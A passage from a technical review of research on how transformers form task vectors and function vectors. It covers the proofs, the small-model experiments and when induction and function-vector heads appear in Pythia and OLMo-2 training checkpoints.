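$$z_\ell \leftarrow z_\ell - \bar z_\ell^{\,\text{ABA}} + \bar z_\ell^{\,\text{ABB}}$$

The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model then gives exactly the answer that the opposite rule requires.

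| What varied | Low diversity | High diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct training prompts | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens: 0%; 100 tokens: 5% | 500 or more tokens: close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |
| Tokens restricted to one role in training | All: near 0% | None: 98% |

These comparisons are not equally informative. The models trained on 200 prompts failed on new prompts altogether, so they had no general rule to flip. The ten-rule condition changed both the number of rules and the pattern length, which went from three tokens to five. The last row is more useful because every model in it did well on ordinary test prompts. When each token had only ever played one role, the model could succeed by memorising those roles. With a vocabulary of 100, such models failed when the test reversed the roles, while models with larger vocabularies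 passed.

A small vocabulary mostly delayed the rule vector. With 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate was low when accuracy first reached 95%, but rose sharply much later in training. Accuracy was already near its ceiling by then, so the change in how the model solved the problem was not visible in the accuracy curve. In the 12-layer model with 50 tokens, the flip rate took about 6.5 times as many steps to rise as accuracy did. A model with two layers and two heads skipped the early method and had a flip rate of 96% as soon as it became accurate. Li and Webb suggest that it was too small for the statistical shortcut the larger model found first.

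Li and Webb also removed features of the transformer that might help with symbols, such as separate roles for the vectors that attention compares and the vectors it copies. Flip rates stayed at about 90–100%. Even a plain network without attention reached 100%, though it took about twice as long as the transformer to become accurate. They conclude that data diversity matters more than architecture. A high flip rate shows that the model represents the rule separately from the tokens. It doesn't show that symbol abstraction heads have formed, since a network without attention can't contain them. The test was less precise in the plain network, where the change affected the whole hidden vector and not just one token's position.

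The rule vector works on prompts with new tokens and overrides the example they contain, so it transfers part of a task. This isn't a full test of a task vector, though, because the example stays in the prompt.

### The connection with function vectors

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) introduced the idea of symbol abstraction heads in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a study of a fully trained model. Llama 3 70B saw two examples of an ABA or ABB rule and completed a third sequence correctly 95% of the time. They found three groups of heads in the model. Symbol abstraction heads in early layers turn tokens into roles, symbolic induction heads in middle layers predict the next role, and retrieval heads in later layers fetch the token that has that role.

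Only the middle group, the symbolic induction heads, is linked to function vectors. Across the model's heads, the symbolic induction score correlated at 0.82 with the function-vector score, but at only 0.13 with the score for ordinary induction heads. Yang, Campbell and colleagues therefore regard the output of symbolic induction heads as function vectors. They calculated the symbolic induction and function-vector scores on ABA and ABB prompts, so the correlation between them doesn't establish that the same heads carry tasks such as mapping a country to its capital.

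Li and Webb's small models never developed symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads. Their training runs can show how a possible earlier step develops, but not how function-vector heads form. Li and Webb suspect that the missing heads require more varied rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies.

### Tasks that vary continuously

In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*, Hong, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on tasks that differ only in a hidden offset $k$, which the model must add to a number. For example, the pairs "5, 9" and "3, 7" show that $k$ is 4, so 2 should give 6. For each offset, they averaged the second attention layer's output at the last position over 200 prompts and treated the average as that offset's task vector.

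With 4, 8 or 16 offsets, these vectors lay almost exactly on a straight line, in order of size. Points between them also worked. If $t_1$ and $t_{10}$ are the vectors for adding 1 and adding 10, then

$$\tfrac23\, t_1 + \tfrac13\, t_{10}$$

should make the model add 4, because $\tfrac23 \times 1 + \tfrac13 \times 10 = 4$. When Hong and colleagues inserted such mixtures, the intended answer was almost always among the model's top three and usually came first. The line isn't universal. With 32 offsets spaced one apart, the vectors formed a small helix, and accuracy reached only about 90%. In a similar experiment with points on a circle, the vectors for different radii lay near a smooth curve, and mixing two of them made the model draw a circle of intermediate size.

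This comes closer to the formal test for a task vector than the labelling and symbol experiments. As in Gibson and colleagues' swap, no attention step comes after the vector is inserted. But the prompt still contains the examples, and the first layer may already have passed some information to the last position. Hong and colleagues also examined only finished models, not checkpoints.

The same paper studies two-step tasks in a pretrained model, Google's Gemma 2 27B. Given "Toronto, Ottawa. Sydney, Canberra. Shanghai," the model has to name the capital of the country that Shanghai is in, although the prompt never mentions countries. Hong and colleagues took the output of two attention heads from a prompt that paired universities with calling codes and patched it into a prompt that paired cities with capitals. The capital of the country from the first prompt then became the model's top answer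 more than 40% of the time and was in its top ten at least 73% of the time. The receiving prompt still determines that the answer should be a capital, so the patch transfers an intermediate result, the country needed for one query, rather than a task vector.

In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on invented facts about 256 subjects, each with eight types of attribute. The text around each fact indicated its type, as "is in" might indicate a country. The model learned the facts but scored near zero when it saw only pairs of subjects and attributes and had to infer the type. Further training on such pairs for half of the subjects fixed this for the other half as well, as did training on pairs with a few words of text in between.

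After this second round of training, the output of the second attention layer formed clusters by attribute type. Vasudeva and colleagues averaged this output for each type. When they shifted the output on new prompts from one type's average towards another's, the model's predictions moved towards the second type. The examples again stayed in the prompt. Smaller shifts were enough when the text in the first round had distinguished the types more clearly. Learning the facts had not taught this model to infer from a prompt which type of fact to give, but it did affect the strength of the resulting task vectors.

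## Mathematical results on why training produces task vectors and what one vector cannot hold

Proofs can help explain why training produces task vectors. Finding one in a trained model shows only that such a solution exists. Researchers simplify a transformer until they can write its average loss as a formula in its weights, then look for critical points, where the loss is flat in every direction. Gradient descent moves the weights downhill, so it slows down near a critical point and can settle there. Some proofs also follow the weights through training. These results hold for every model that meets the assumptions, not just the ones somebody has trained. But the assumptions are strong, so the predictions still need testing in real models.

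### Task vectors in a linear transformer

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* analyses a transformer with linear attention, which uses the raw match scores between positions without converting them to shares that sum to one. The model also lacks the usual networks that process each position separately. Each task is a random $d \times d$ matrix $W$, and each demonstration pairs a random input $x_i$ with the output $y_i = Wx_i$.

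The prompt imitates the "France → Paris" format, with separate positions for the input, the arrow and the output. Demonstration $i$ therefore takes up three columns:

$$\begin{bmatrix} x_i & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & y_i \end{bmatrix}$$

Each column is the hidden state at one position, with the top half for inputs and the bottom half for outputs. The arrow's column, in the middle, starts empty. The query comes last and has the same three columns, but its output column is also empty, and the model has to write its answer there.

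Dong and colleagues restrict the weights so that attention handles inputs, outputs and positions separately. For normally distributed inputs and tasks, they prove that the loss has critical points with a particular structure. At these points, the first layer merges each input with its output and also fills each arrow with a weighted sum of the demonstrations. The later layers estimate $W$ by a form of gradient descent. If the columns of $X$ and $Y$ are the demonstrations' inputs and outputs, arrow $j$ holds

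$$z_j = \begin{bmatrix} \alpha_1 X\beta_j \\ \alpha_2 Y\beta_j \end{bmatrix}$$

where $\beta_j$ lists the weights of the demonstrations and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set the scale. This is the task vector. Because the task is linear, the weighted sum is itself a correct demonstration, apart from scale. For example, if the task is doubling, adding 1 → 2 and 3 → 6 gives 4 → 8. When Dong and colleagues trained models of this kind, the weights took on the predicted structure, and a transplanted arrow state worked about as well as one ordinary demonstration.

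The theorem doesn't show that training favours a task vector, because it allows every $\beta_j$ to be zero. A further result for two layers helps to explain why the loss is indifferent. The second layer estimates $W$ by adding up the product of output and input over all positions. The demonstrations contribute $YX^\top$. Dong and colleagues prove that at any minimum of the required form, $\sum_j \beta_j\beta_j^\top$ is a multiple $\lambda$ of the identity matrix, so the arrows contribute, apart from scale,

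$$\sum_j Y\beta_j (X\beta_j)^\top = Y\Big(\sum_j \beta_j\beta_j^\top\Big)X^\top = \lambda\, YX^\top$$

The arrows therefore only repeat the estimate that the demonstrations already provide, and empty arrows ($\lambda = 0$) would work equally well. Models trained with and without arrows did reach the same accuracy.

Dropout, a training technique that blanks random parts of a network, can break the tie. In the analysis, it blanks whole positions. If a demonstration is blanked, the arrows still hold a partial copy of it. The analysis predicts that dropout spreads the weights over the demonstrations, and that later demonstrations get more weight when each position can attend only to earlier ones. Dong and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model by altering one demonstration at a time and measuring how far the task vector moved. But developers often train language models without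 dropout. The paper suggests that position encodings and normalisation disturb the network in a similar way, but this remains unproved.

### A mapping that one demonstration cannot determine

Based on this model, Dong and colleagues propose the linear combination conjecture, under which an injected task vector acts as a single demonstration formed as a weighted sum of the real ones. The 2026 conference version of *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* describes the vector more loosely, as one demonstration distilled from the originals.

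If the conjecture is right, a bare prompt with a task vector is equivalent to a prompt with one demonstration, and the model's estimate of the task is

$$W' = Y\beta\,(X\beta)^\top$$

This matrix has rank one, so its outputs all lie on a single line, in the direction of $Y\beta$. The query affects only an output's position on that line.

Suppose the task is to swap two numbers, and the demonstrations are (1, 0) → (0, 1) and (0, 1) → (1, 0). Used separately, they give

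$$YX^\top = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

which is the correct matrix. Added together, they become (1, 1) → (1, 1), which fits "swap the numbers" and "leave them alone" equally well. The estimate $W'$ now gives (1, 1) for both original inputs. Unequal weights don't help. If the second demonstration counts half as much, the sum is (1, ½) → (½, 1), and the estimates for the two inputs are (½, 1) and (¼, ½). Both point in the same direction, although the correct answers are perpendicular.

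The same argument covers any task that maps $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$. With a rank-one matrix, both outputs lie on one line, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix again gives $x = c^2x$, so $c$ is 1 or −1. A rank-one matrix can therefore copy a vector or negate it, but it cannot in general swap two vectors.

To test this in language models, Dong and colleagues combined familiar tasks with their inverses. In the combined letter task, "a" becomes "A" and "B" becomes "b". These are some of the accuracies for Llama 7B with ten demonstrations:

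| Task | One way, demonstrations | One way, vector | Both ways, demonstrations | Both ways, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to uppercase | 100% | 91% | 100% | 55% |
| Present tense to gerund | 99% | 95% | 80% | 41% |
| Singular to plural | 88% | 78% | 76% | 51% |
| English to French | 83% | 84% | 54% | 35% |
| Antonyms | 89% | 83% | 83% | 73% |

The letter task is the clearest case because the model still solved it perfectly from demonstrations. With the vector, it produced the right letter but not reliably in the right case. The French result is less informative because the combined task was also much harder with demonstrations.

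Antonyms and copying (98% with the vector) were the exceptions. Dong and colleagues match them to the two cases that a rank-one matrix can handle, treating "happy" and "sad" as opposite vectors. The model may also have a ready-made vector for finding antonyms but not for switching a letter to the opposite case, because finding antonyms is a single familiar task in ordinary text and switching case is much rarer.

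If each vector acts as one demonstration, several different vectors should do better than one. In Llama 13B, Dong and colleagues put a different vector at every arrow of a prompt that also contained four real demonstrations. Accuracy on the combined tasks was 72.5%, compared with 70.4% when they put a vector at only the last arrow. This 2.1-point gain is small for a change that should remove the supposed bottleneck.

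### Learning to retrieve a task direction

In *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) study a model closer to a real transformer, but they assume much more about the data. Their one-layer model uses softmax attention, normalises the attention output and adds the query to it. They track how its weights change during gradient descent.

In their setting, every task $k$ has a direction $a_k$, such as "capital", and a perpendicular direction $b_k$ that distinguishes pairs within the task. An input word is roughly $0.1a_k + b_k$ or $0.1a_k - b_k$, and its answer is $a_k + b_k$ or $a_k - b_k$, with the same sign. So

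$$y \approx a_k + x$$

If attention supplies $a_k$, adding the query is enough to make the right answer the best match in the vocabulary.

Bu and colleagues prove that the training data determine whether attention learns to supply $a_k$ alone. When the model trains on question-and-answer sentences that name the task, its attention output comes to point mainly along $a_k$. It can then solve prompts made of demonstrations with an error as small as desired, if the prompts are long enough and the noise is low. When the model trains on demonstrations, the output mixes $a_k$ with $b_k$, and the error never falls below a fixed level. In their simulation, the error was still about 20% after 5,000 epochs on demonstrations, but it reached zero after 2,000 epochs on question-and-answer sentences.

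The difference comes from the input to attention. In a question, the words before the query include the name of the task, but none of them contains $b_k$. In a prompt of demonstrations, every pair contains $b_k$ with a random positive or negative sign. These signs don't cancel exactly in a finite training set, and the model memorises the imbalance.

Both halves of the result fit poorly with experiments on less restricted models. Yang and colleagues' transformers formed task vectors after training only on demonstrations. They saw new prompts at every step, which may have evened out such imbalances. Vasudeva and colleagues' transformer learned facts from sentences but could not infer the type of fact from bare pairs until it had trained on some such pairs.

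The theorem shows how attention can learn to retrieve an existing task direction, but it doesn't explain where that direction comes from, because every answer word contains $a_k$ before training starts. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that word representations in a real model change during training, and suggest that they may develop together with the ability to retrieve tasks.

### Training tasks limit what a model can infer

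Kwon and colleagues study how the spread of training tasks limits what a model can infer from a prompt. They use "task vector" to mean the regression weights $w$, not a hidden state. They train a one-layer linear model on tasks whose regression weights come from two subspaces that together span $q$ dimensions.

They prove that the best such model can also solve tasks that mix the two subspaces, even if no such mixture occurred in training. With very long prompts, its only remaining error is the noise in the outputs, $\sigma^2$. For tasks whose weights lie at an angle $\theta$ to the space spanned by the training tasks, the expected squared error is

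$$q \sin^2\theta + \sigma^2$$

The model first averages the examples into an estimate of $w$. Its learned matrix then keeps the part of that estimate within the training span and removes the rest. At an angle of 30 degrees, the model loses a quarter of the expected squared length of $w$, however many examples the prompt contains. A six-layer GPT-2 trained on the same problem showed a similar pattern.

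Unlike the rank limit, this one restricts which tasks a model can infer at all, even when all the demonstrations stay in the prompt. The linear model answers without storing a task vector at any position, so the theorem doesn't explain how one forms.

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, looked for a comparable subspace in Llama 3 8B. They gave the model prompts about factual relations, disrupted the demonstrations so they no longer shared one relation, and patched in part of the hidden state from an intact prompt. Patching in a subspace of about 70 of the 4,096 dimensions restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy. Patching in the remaining dimensions restored none, and random subspaces of the same size had little effect. The task information in these prompts was therefore compact, but the paper's proofs concern standard regression methods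 and don't show that a transformer must work this way.

### Whether a simple sum is enough

The conjecture of Dong and colleagues has two parts: that the demonstrations add up, and that the sum works like one demonstration. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, provide good evidence for the first part. They computed a function vector $v$ from a single prompt, then blocked attention so that the last token could see only the query and one demonstration, which gave a separate vector $v_i$ for each. They fitted

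$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} \omega_i v_i$$

with weights $\omega_i$ that depend on a demonstration's place in the prompt and stay the same across a batch of prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, the average cosine similarity between the sum and the real function vector was at least 0.925 (1 would mean the same direction). Adding the sum to zero-shot prompts had most of the effect of the original.

This doesn't confirm the rank limit, because the sums in the two papers have different terms. In the linear model, the terms are the pairs themselves, such as France and Paris. Each $v_i$, by contrast, may already represent "country to capital", in which case adding several strengthens the task signal without blending the pairs into one artificial example.

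A plain average also leaves out how demonstrations affect one another. Wang and colleagues built prompts in which two thirds of the examples were ambiguous. An example like "cut → cut" is ambiguous because it fits both "past tense" and "copy the word". In ten-example prompts for the past tense, three examples identified the task. These three received 32% of the function-vector heads' attention to the examples when the model processed each example in isolation, and 61% when later examples could draw on earlier ones. The final vector is still close to a sum, but the model has to process the demonstrations together to weight them well.

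Wang and colleagues also prove a result for a nonlinear model that predicts

$$\hat y = \phi\Big(x_{n+1},\; \sum_{i=1}^n a_i\,\psi(x_i, y_i)\Big)$$

Here $\psi$ encodes each example, $a_i$ is the attention it receives, and $\phi$ applies the result to the query. This matches the encoder, average and decoder that Gibson and colleagues found in their Markov-chain models. There are two possible tasks, with answers of 1 or −1, and the loss penalises long vectors and abrupt changes in $\phi$. At any global minimum that does better than chance, all unambiguous examples of a task have the same vector, and the two tasks have exactly opposite vectors. Ambiguous examples get no attention if the prompt also contains an unambiguous one. The penalties lead to opposite vectors because these are as far apart as possible for a given length, so $\phi$ can change gradually between them.

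The rank limit need not apply to a model like this, because the function $\phi$ already contains both tasks and the vector only has to select one. For example, a single number could select between "swap the numbers" and "leave them alone" in a decoder that had learned both. The limit matters when the model must construct an unfamiliar mapping from the demonstrations, as the linear transformer does.

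Xiong and colleagues question whether adding a vector is the right operation in the first place. They start from an identity for the output $u$ of one attention head:

$$u = s\,u' + b$$

Here $u'$ is what the head would output if it could not attend to the demonstrations, $b$ is what the demonstrations contribute to its output, and $s$ is the share of its attention on other positions. If 70% of a head's attention is on the demonstrations, $s$ is 0.3. The identity is exact for every prompt because attention shares add up to one. A function vector adds something like $b$ but leaves out the scaling by $s$.

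Their task operator stores average values of $s$ and $b$ and applies both to zero-shot prompts. Since $s$ multiplies the current output, the change depends on the query. In Qwen3 4B, an operator restricted to the fixed words of the prompt template scored 67% on translation and 100% on uppercase. With only the scaling or only the addition, refitted to work alone, it scored 0% on both. This shows that adding the demonstrations' average contribution at many places can fail badly without the matching scaling. A fixed vector does not always fail, since the Hendel method scored 44% on translation and 92% on uppercase.

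Even with both parts, the template-only operator mostly failed at reversing sequences because it did not act on the input and output tokens. This limit concerns which positions need information, whereas rank limits the kind of mapping one vector can carry. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, also conclude from a large-scale study that models spread task knowledge over several vectors.

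### Depth, natural text and timing

The proofs explain very little about the effect of depth. Bu and colleagues, Kwon and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues each analyse a single attention layer. Dong and colleagues allow any number of layers, but their task vector forms in the first, and the later layers repeat much the same kind of step. In language models, the best layer for a task vector is usually an intermediate one, and some of the deeper regression models of Yang and colleagues had no usable vector. Linear theories may still describe part of what happens after a vector forms. Yang et al. (2026), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, found that later layers of language models act on task vectors in a largely linear way, mostly by rotating the early ones and rescaling the late ones.

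The proofs also assume training data much simpler than natural text. Three of the four analyses that model training data use only prompts full of demonstrations, and the training sentences in Bu and colleagues' analysis explicitly name the task. A language model has to learn from ordinary writing what the words mean, which tasks exist and when a series of examples illustrates a task. None of the proofs explains how a task direction could form under those conditions.

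Results about critical points and global minima can't predict when a task vector appears, because they don't describe the path that training takes. Bu and colleagues do describe one: the strength of the task direction grows in proportion to training time at first, and later roughly with its square root. Kwon and colleagues calculate how much overlap between two tasks shortens the initial plateau, compared with training on one broad task that covers the same directions. If $\kappa$ is the share of each task's directions that both have in common, the ratio of the two plateau lengths is approximately

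$$\frac{1 + \kappa}{1 + \sqrt{\kappa}}$$

This is never below about 0.83, so overlap shortens the time by at most about 17%. Training on six families together shortened the time Kim and colleagues' transformers took on linear regression by about 95%. The two-task linear model therefore predicts the direction of the effect but accounts for little of its size. Similarly, Gibson and colleagues' theory of when induction heads form predicted the wrong timing for models with rotary position encoding.

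## Checkpoints of public language models: when the heads that carry tasks appear

Saved checkpoints can help show when task vectors appear in real language models, which can't be determined from the proofs. EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints for each of its Pythia models, covering 143,000 training steps. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints from each of seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Induction heads formed early in training. Function-vector heads formed much later, and many of them had first behaved like induction heads.

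They also disabled both kinds of head in 12 finished models to find out which kind matters more for in-context learning. The models were the same seven Pythia models, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B.

### Scoring the heads

The induction score uses a sequence of 50 random tokens, $r_1, \dots, r_{50}$, followed by the same tokens again, $r'_1, \dots, r'_{50}$. The score for head $a$ adds up the attention that it gives, at the second copy of each token, to whatever followed the first copy:

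$$S_I(a, r) = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

Here $a_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$ is the share of the head's attention on $r_{i+1}$ while the model processes $r'_i$. Yin and Steinhardt average the score over 1,000 random sequences and scale it to lie between 0 and 1. For example, in the sequence "cup tree lamp cup tree lamp", if a head puts 90% of its attention on the first "tree" at the second "cup", and 70% on the first "lamp" at the second "tree", its average over those two positions is 0.8.

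The function-vector score is the causal indirect effect defined by Todd and colleagues. It measures how much the probability of the right answer rises when a head's average output on correct prompts replaces its output on a prompt with shuffled labels. If the model gives "Cairo" a probability of 5% on a prompt with shuffled capitals, and 11% after the replacement, the head's score for that prompt is 0.06. If the same head scores 0.02 on antonyms, its average over the two tasks is 0.04. Yin and Steinhardt averaged over 37 tasks, with 100 prompts for each.

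The induction heads and function-vector heads are the top 2% of heads by induction score and function-vector score, respectively. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. The function-vector heads were also slightly deeper on average. Still, the scores are related. In most models, the function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score. In a model with 1,024 heads, such as Pythia 6.9B, that means a rank of roughly 50th to 100th. Most heads score low on both measures, so a head can rank this high without having a high score.

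### What finished models need

Yin and Steinhardt disabled a head by replacing its output with an average over many prompts, which removed its information about the current prompt. They disabled between 1% and 20% of the heads at a time and measured accuracy on 19 tasks. For this experiment, they had chosen the function-vector heads using other tasks.

Disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy the most, but disabling induction heads also reduced it more than disabling random heads did. The two results became more alike as the number of disabled heads grew, partly because the two lists then had more heads in common. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment, sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when they disabled induction heads, and vice versa.

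With this rule, disabling induction heads in models above 1 billion parameters did about as little harm as disabling random heads, while disabling function-vector heads still caused a large drop in performance. The difference between the two kinds of head grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, both mattered about equally.

Yin and Steinhardt got a different result when they measured the token-loss difference, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, disabling induction heads reduced this measure more than disabling function-vector heads did, although the gap was smaller in larger models. They think the choice of measure is the main reason their conclusions about induction heads differ from those of Olsson and colleagues.

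In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast in newly trained models. Their main comparison uses three models based on one 36-layer design: an ordinary model, a model that grew from four layers to 36 by copying its own layers, and a model that runs one block of eight layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance (on prompts with a few demonstrations) more than removing induction heads did, while the token-loss difference suffered more when induction heads were removed. The grown and looped models depended more on induction heads than the ordinary one did, even for few-shot tasks.

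As these models trained, their few-shot performance improved, but the token-loss difference shrank because predictions of early tokens improved more than those of later ones. The token-loss difference can therefore shrink without a model getting worse at in-context learning.

### The timeline in Pythia

Yin and Steinhardt found the same order in all seven Pythia models:

| Measure | Starts to rise | Later course |
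|---|---|---|
| Induction score | Around step 1,000 | Jumps, then levels off or falls slightly |
| Few-shot accuracy | Around the same time | Rises gradually |
| Function-vector score | Around step 16,000 | Still rising at step 143,000 |

Each training step covers about 2 million tokens, so the induction heads were present after about 2 billion tokens and the function-vector heads after about 34 billion.

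Few-shot accuracy started to rise about 15,000 steps before the function-vector scores did, so function-vector heads can't explain the first gains unless they already had an effect too weak to notice. Induction heads could explain some of these gains, because the answer to some of the tasks, such as choosing the first item in a list, is in the prompt. Other tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears among the demonstrations.

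*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* gives an idea of how much copying can contribute. The study trained a 1-billion-parameter model with Pythia's settings for 19,900 steps. With five demonstrations, the model classified a text's sentiment correctly 64.6% of the time. When none of the demonstrations had the right label, its accuracy was 2.7%.

The induction score depends only on where a head attends in a sequence of random tokens, but the function-vector score depends on the probability of the right answer, so it also reflects what the rest of the model can do. If a model hasn't learned the capital of Egypt, no head can raise the probability of "Cairo" by much, even if the head's output already represents the task. Some of the 15,000-step delay in the function-vector score's rise could therefore be the time the model needed to learn facts and words. Task decodability, which Han and colleagues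 measured in checkpoints of OLMo-7B, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the answer.

The timeline also shows when the heads appear, not when a function vector first becomes usable. Yin and Steinhardt tested whole function vectors only in finished models. They built the vectors from the top 2% of heads and added them to prompts with shuffled labels. This restored most of the accuracy in every model except Pythia 2.8B. Hendel and colleagues had also found that a transplanted hidden state did badly at English to Spanish in that model. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that Pythia 2.8B's attention heads, which output 80 numbers each, are too small. But the heads in GPT-2 XL output only 64, and its function vector worked.

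In Kapl and colleagues' models, function-vector heads again appeared later than induction heads. The grown model ended with lower function-vector scores than the ordinary one but better few-shot performance, so the scores aren't a reliable way to compare different models' abilities.

### From induction head to function-vector head

Yin and Steinhardt also took the top heads at the end of training and looked up each head's scores at earlier checkpoints. Many of the final function-vector heads once had induction scores as high as those of dedicated induction heads, but these scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. The final induction heads, by contrast, had low function-vector scores at every checkpoint.

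Yin and Steinhardt summarise this as a one-way change, in which induction heads turn into function-vector heads but never the reverse. However, other function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout training, and many induction heads never changed. The absence of reverse changes is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because function-vector heads appeared only after step 16,000. To change in that direction, a head would have had to become a function-vector head late and then stop being one while function-vector scores were still rising.

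Yin and Steinhardt consider two explanations. The first is that induction heads are precursors: a model would first learn to match and copy, then turn some of those heads into function-vector heads because these work better for in-context learning. This fits the order in which the heads appear and the histories of individual heads, but it doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. They also cite the small effect of disabling induction heads in finished models. This is weak evidence about training, since a head that once helped the model learn may no longer matter in the finished model.

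The second explanation is that one head does several jobs. A head may keep performing induction while it takes on other work, and its induction score falls because its attention is spread over more places. This would explain why the scores are correlated without one mechanism developing from the other. Yin and Steinhardt object that disabling function-vector heads without high induction scores still has a large effect, which would be surprising if the important work depended on combining the two mechanisms.

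This objection depends on how well the experiment separated the two kinds of head. The exclusion rule exempts only the top 2% of induction heads, and the typical function-vector head ranks just below them, in the top 5–10%, so some of the disabled heads may still have been doing some induction. A stricter rule that excluded every head with more than a negligible induction score would test the second explanation better.

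### Training with fewer induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt proposed a test of the precursor hypothesis: remove induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still develop. This is difficult to do directly. The researchers behind *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* tried two methods, and neither worked:

- They added a penalty for the attention pattern of induction heads. The model learned to copy anyway, by attending to a neighbouring token that also held the information.
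- They reset the weights of any head whose matching score went above 0.3. The model then grew about three times as many induction heads as usual. When they also reset the optimiser's records for those heads, training got stuck.

A method called Hapax, which removes the reward for copying, was more successful. If a pair of neighbouring tokens has already occurred in the context, the second token of the repeated pair doesn't count towards the training loss. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens. In an ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a matching score above 80%, but in the Hapax model only one did. The Hapax model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than in the ordinary model.

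Having less training data doesn't by itself explain the loss of copying. In a control run, the researchers excluded the same number of tokens at random. After 5,000 steps, the control model repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for Hapax.

Function-vector heads still developed in the Hapax model, and disabling them hurt in-context learning more than disabling the heads with the highest matching scores. On 34 tasks that require more than copying, the Hapax model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. When no demonstration contained the right answer, the Hapax model scored higher, at 22.1% compared with 15.1%. On this stricter test, both models began to improve at about the same point in training.

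So function-vector heads can develop without a large group of strong induction heads forming first. A weaker form of the precursor hypothesis could still be true, because Hapax didn't eliminate the matching pattern. Of the ten heads with the highest matching scores in the Hapax model, six made the matched token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model. Those six kept the attention pattern of an induction head but not its copying, and function-vector heads may be able to build on that pattern alone. The study identified the function-vector heads in the Hapax model but didn't trace how they behaved earlier in training.

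The Hapax model may also have learned a different mechanism because the usual one was unavailable. Disabling just the top two previous-token heads, which supply the information that induction heads match, brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero, while the Hapax model lost less accuracy. Induction heads could therefore be the normal starting point for some function-vector heads without being necessary for them.

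*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) reports evidence for a closer link between induction heads and in-context learning. Chen and colleagues estimated which training examples contributed most to induction heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, then retrained the models with those examples removed or repeated. Many of the examples were highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX code. Removing the selected examples, up to 10% of the data, delayed the induction heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating random examples had no such effect. In-context learning improved or worsened along with the induction heads.

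This shows that the same data affect both, but not necessarily that one causes the other, since repetitive text could also teach a model to use its context in other ways. The models were also small, and in Yin and Steinhardt's smallest model, induction heads mattered about as much as function-vector heads. Chen and colleagues targeted induction heads and previous-token heads, so their results don't directly test whether induction heads help function-vector heads form.

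### Copying, withholding and matching in OLMo-2

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, used checkpoints of OLMo-2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, to track how models handle arbitrary labels. Each prompt has four labelled sentences and a query. For example, one sentence about an omelette and another about pancakes might be labelled "foo", while two sentences praising films or books are labelled "bar". The query is about a steak, so the answer should be "foo". In a second version, each sentence has a different label, such as "foo", "bar", "vex" and "baz".

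The two versions allow three measurements. The first is whether the model answers with one of the labels when labels repeat, which it can do by simple copying. The second is whether it answers with a label when none repeats. There is then little sign that the labels stand for anything, and the model may continue with some other word. The third is whether, even then, it gives "foo" a higher probability than "bar", which requires matching the steak with the omelette by class.

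| Behaviour | OLMo-2 1B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a repeated label | At the first checkpoint (21 billion tokens) | At the first checkpoint (42 billion tokens) |
| Usually withholds labels that don't repeat | Begins between 315 and 839 billion tokens | Already at 42 billion tokens |
| Favours the label of the matching class | Never | By 630 billion tokens |

Gao and Gao conclude that the parts of the circuit develop in a fixed order, with copying first, then withholding, then retrieval by class. Neither model shows the whole sequence. The 1B model goes from copying to withholding but never reaches retrieval, while the 7B model already does the first two at its first checkpoint. One would also expect this order, because withholding a label is of no use until the model has learned to copy one.

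The evidence for the last stage is thin because each checkpoint was tested on only 30 prompts. At 630 billion tokens, the 7B model answered 20 of the 30 correctly (67%). If this means choosing correctly between two labels, random guessing would do at least as well about 5% of the time. Size can't be the only reason the 1B model failed, because Gao and Gao found the same kinds of heads in a fully trained Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. They also tested six checkpoints of Pythia 1.4B, and all performed at chance.

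As in the Pythia timeline, copying comes early and a more abstract use of the demonstrations comes late. In the finished models that Gao and Gao studied in detail, the heads that retrieve labels work like induction heads that match classes instead of tokens. But the OLMo-2 test measured the model's answers, not function-vector scores, and didn't follow individual heads, so it can't show whether the later heads developed from the earlier ones.

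### How much the dates can vary

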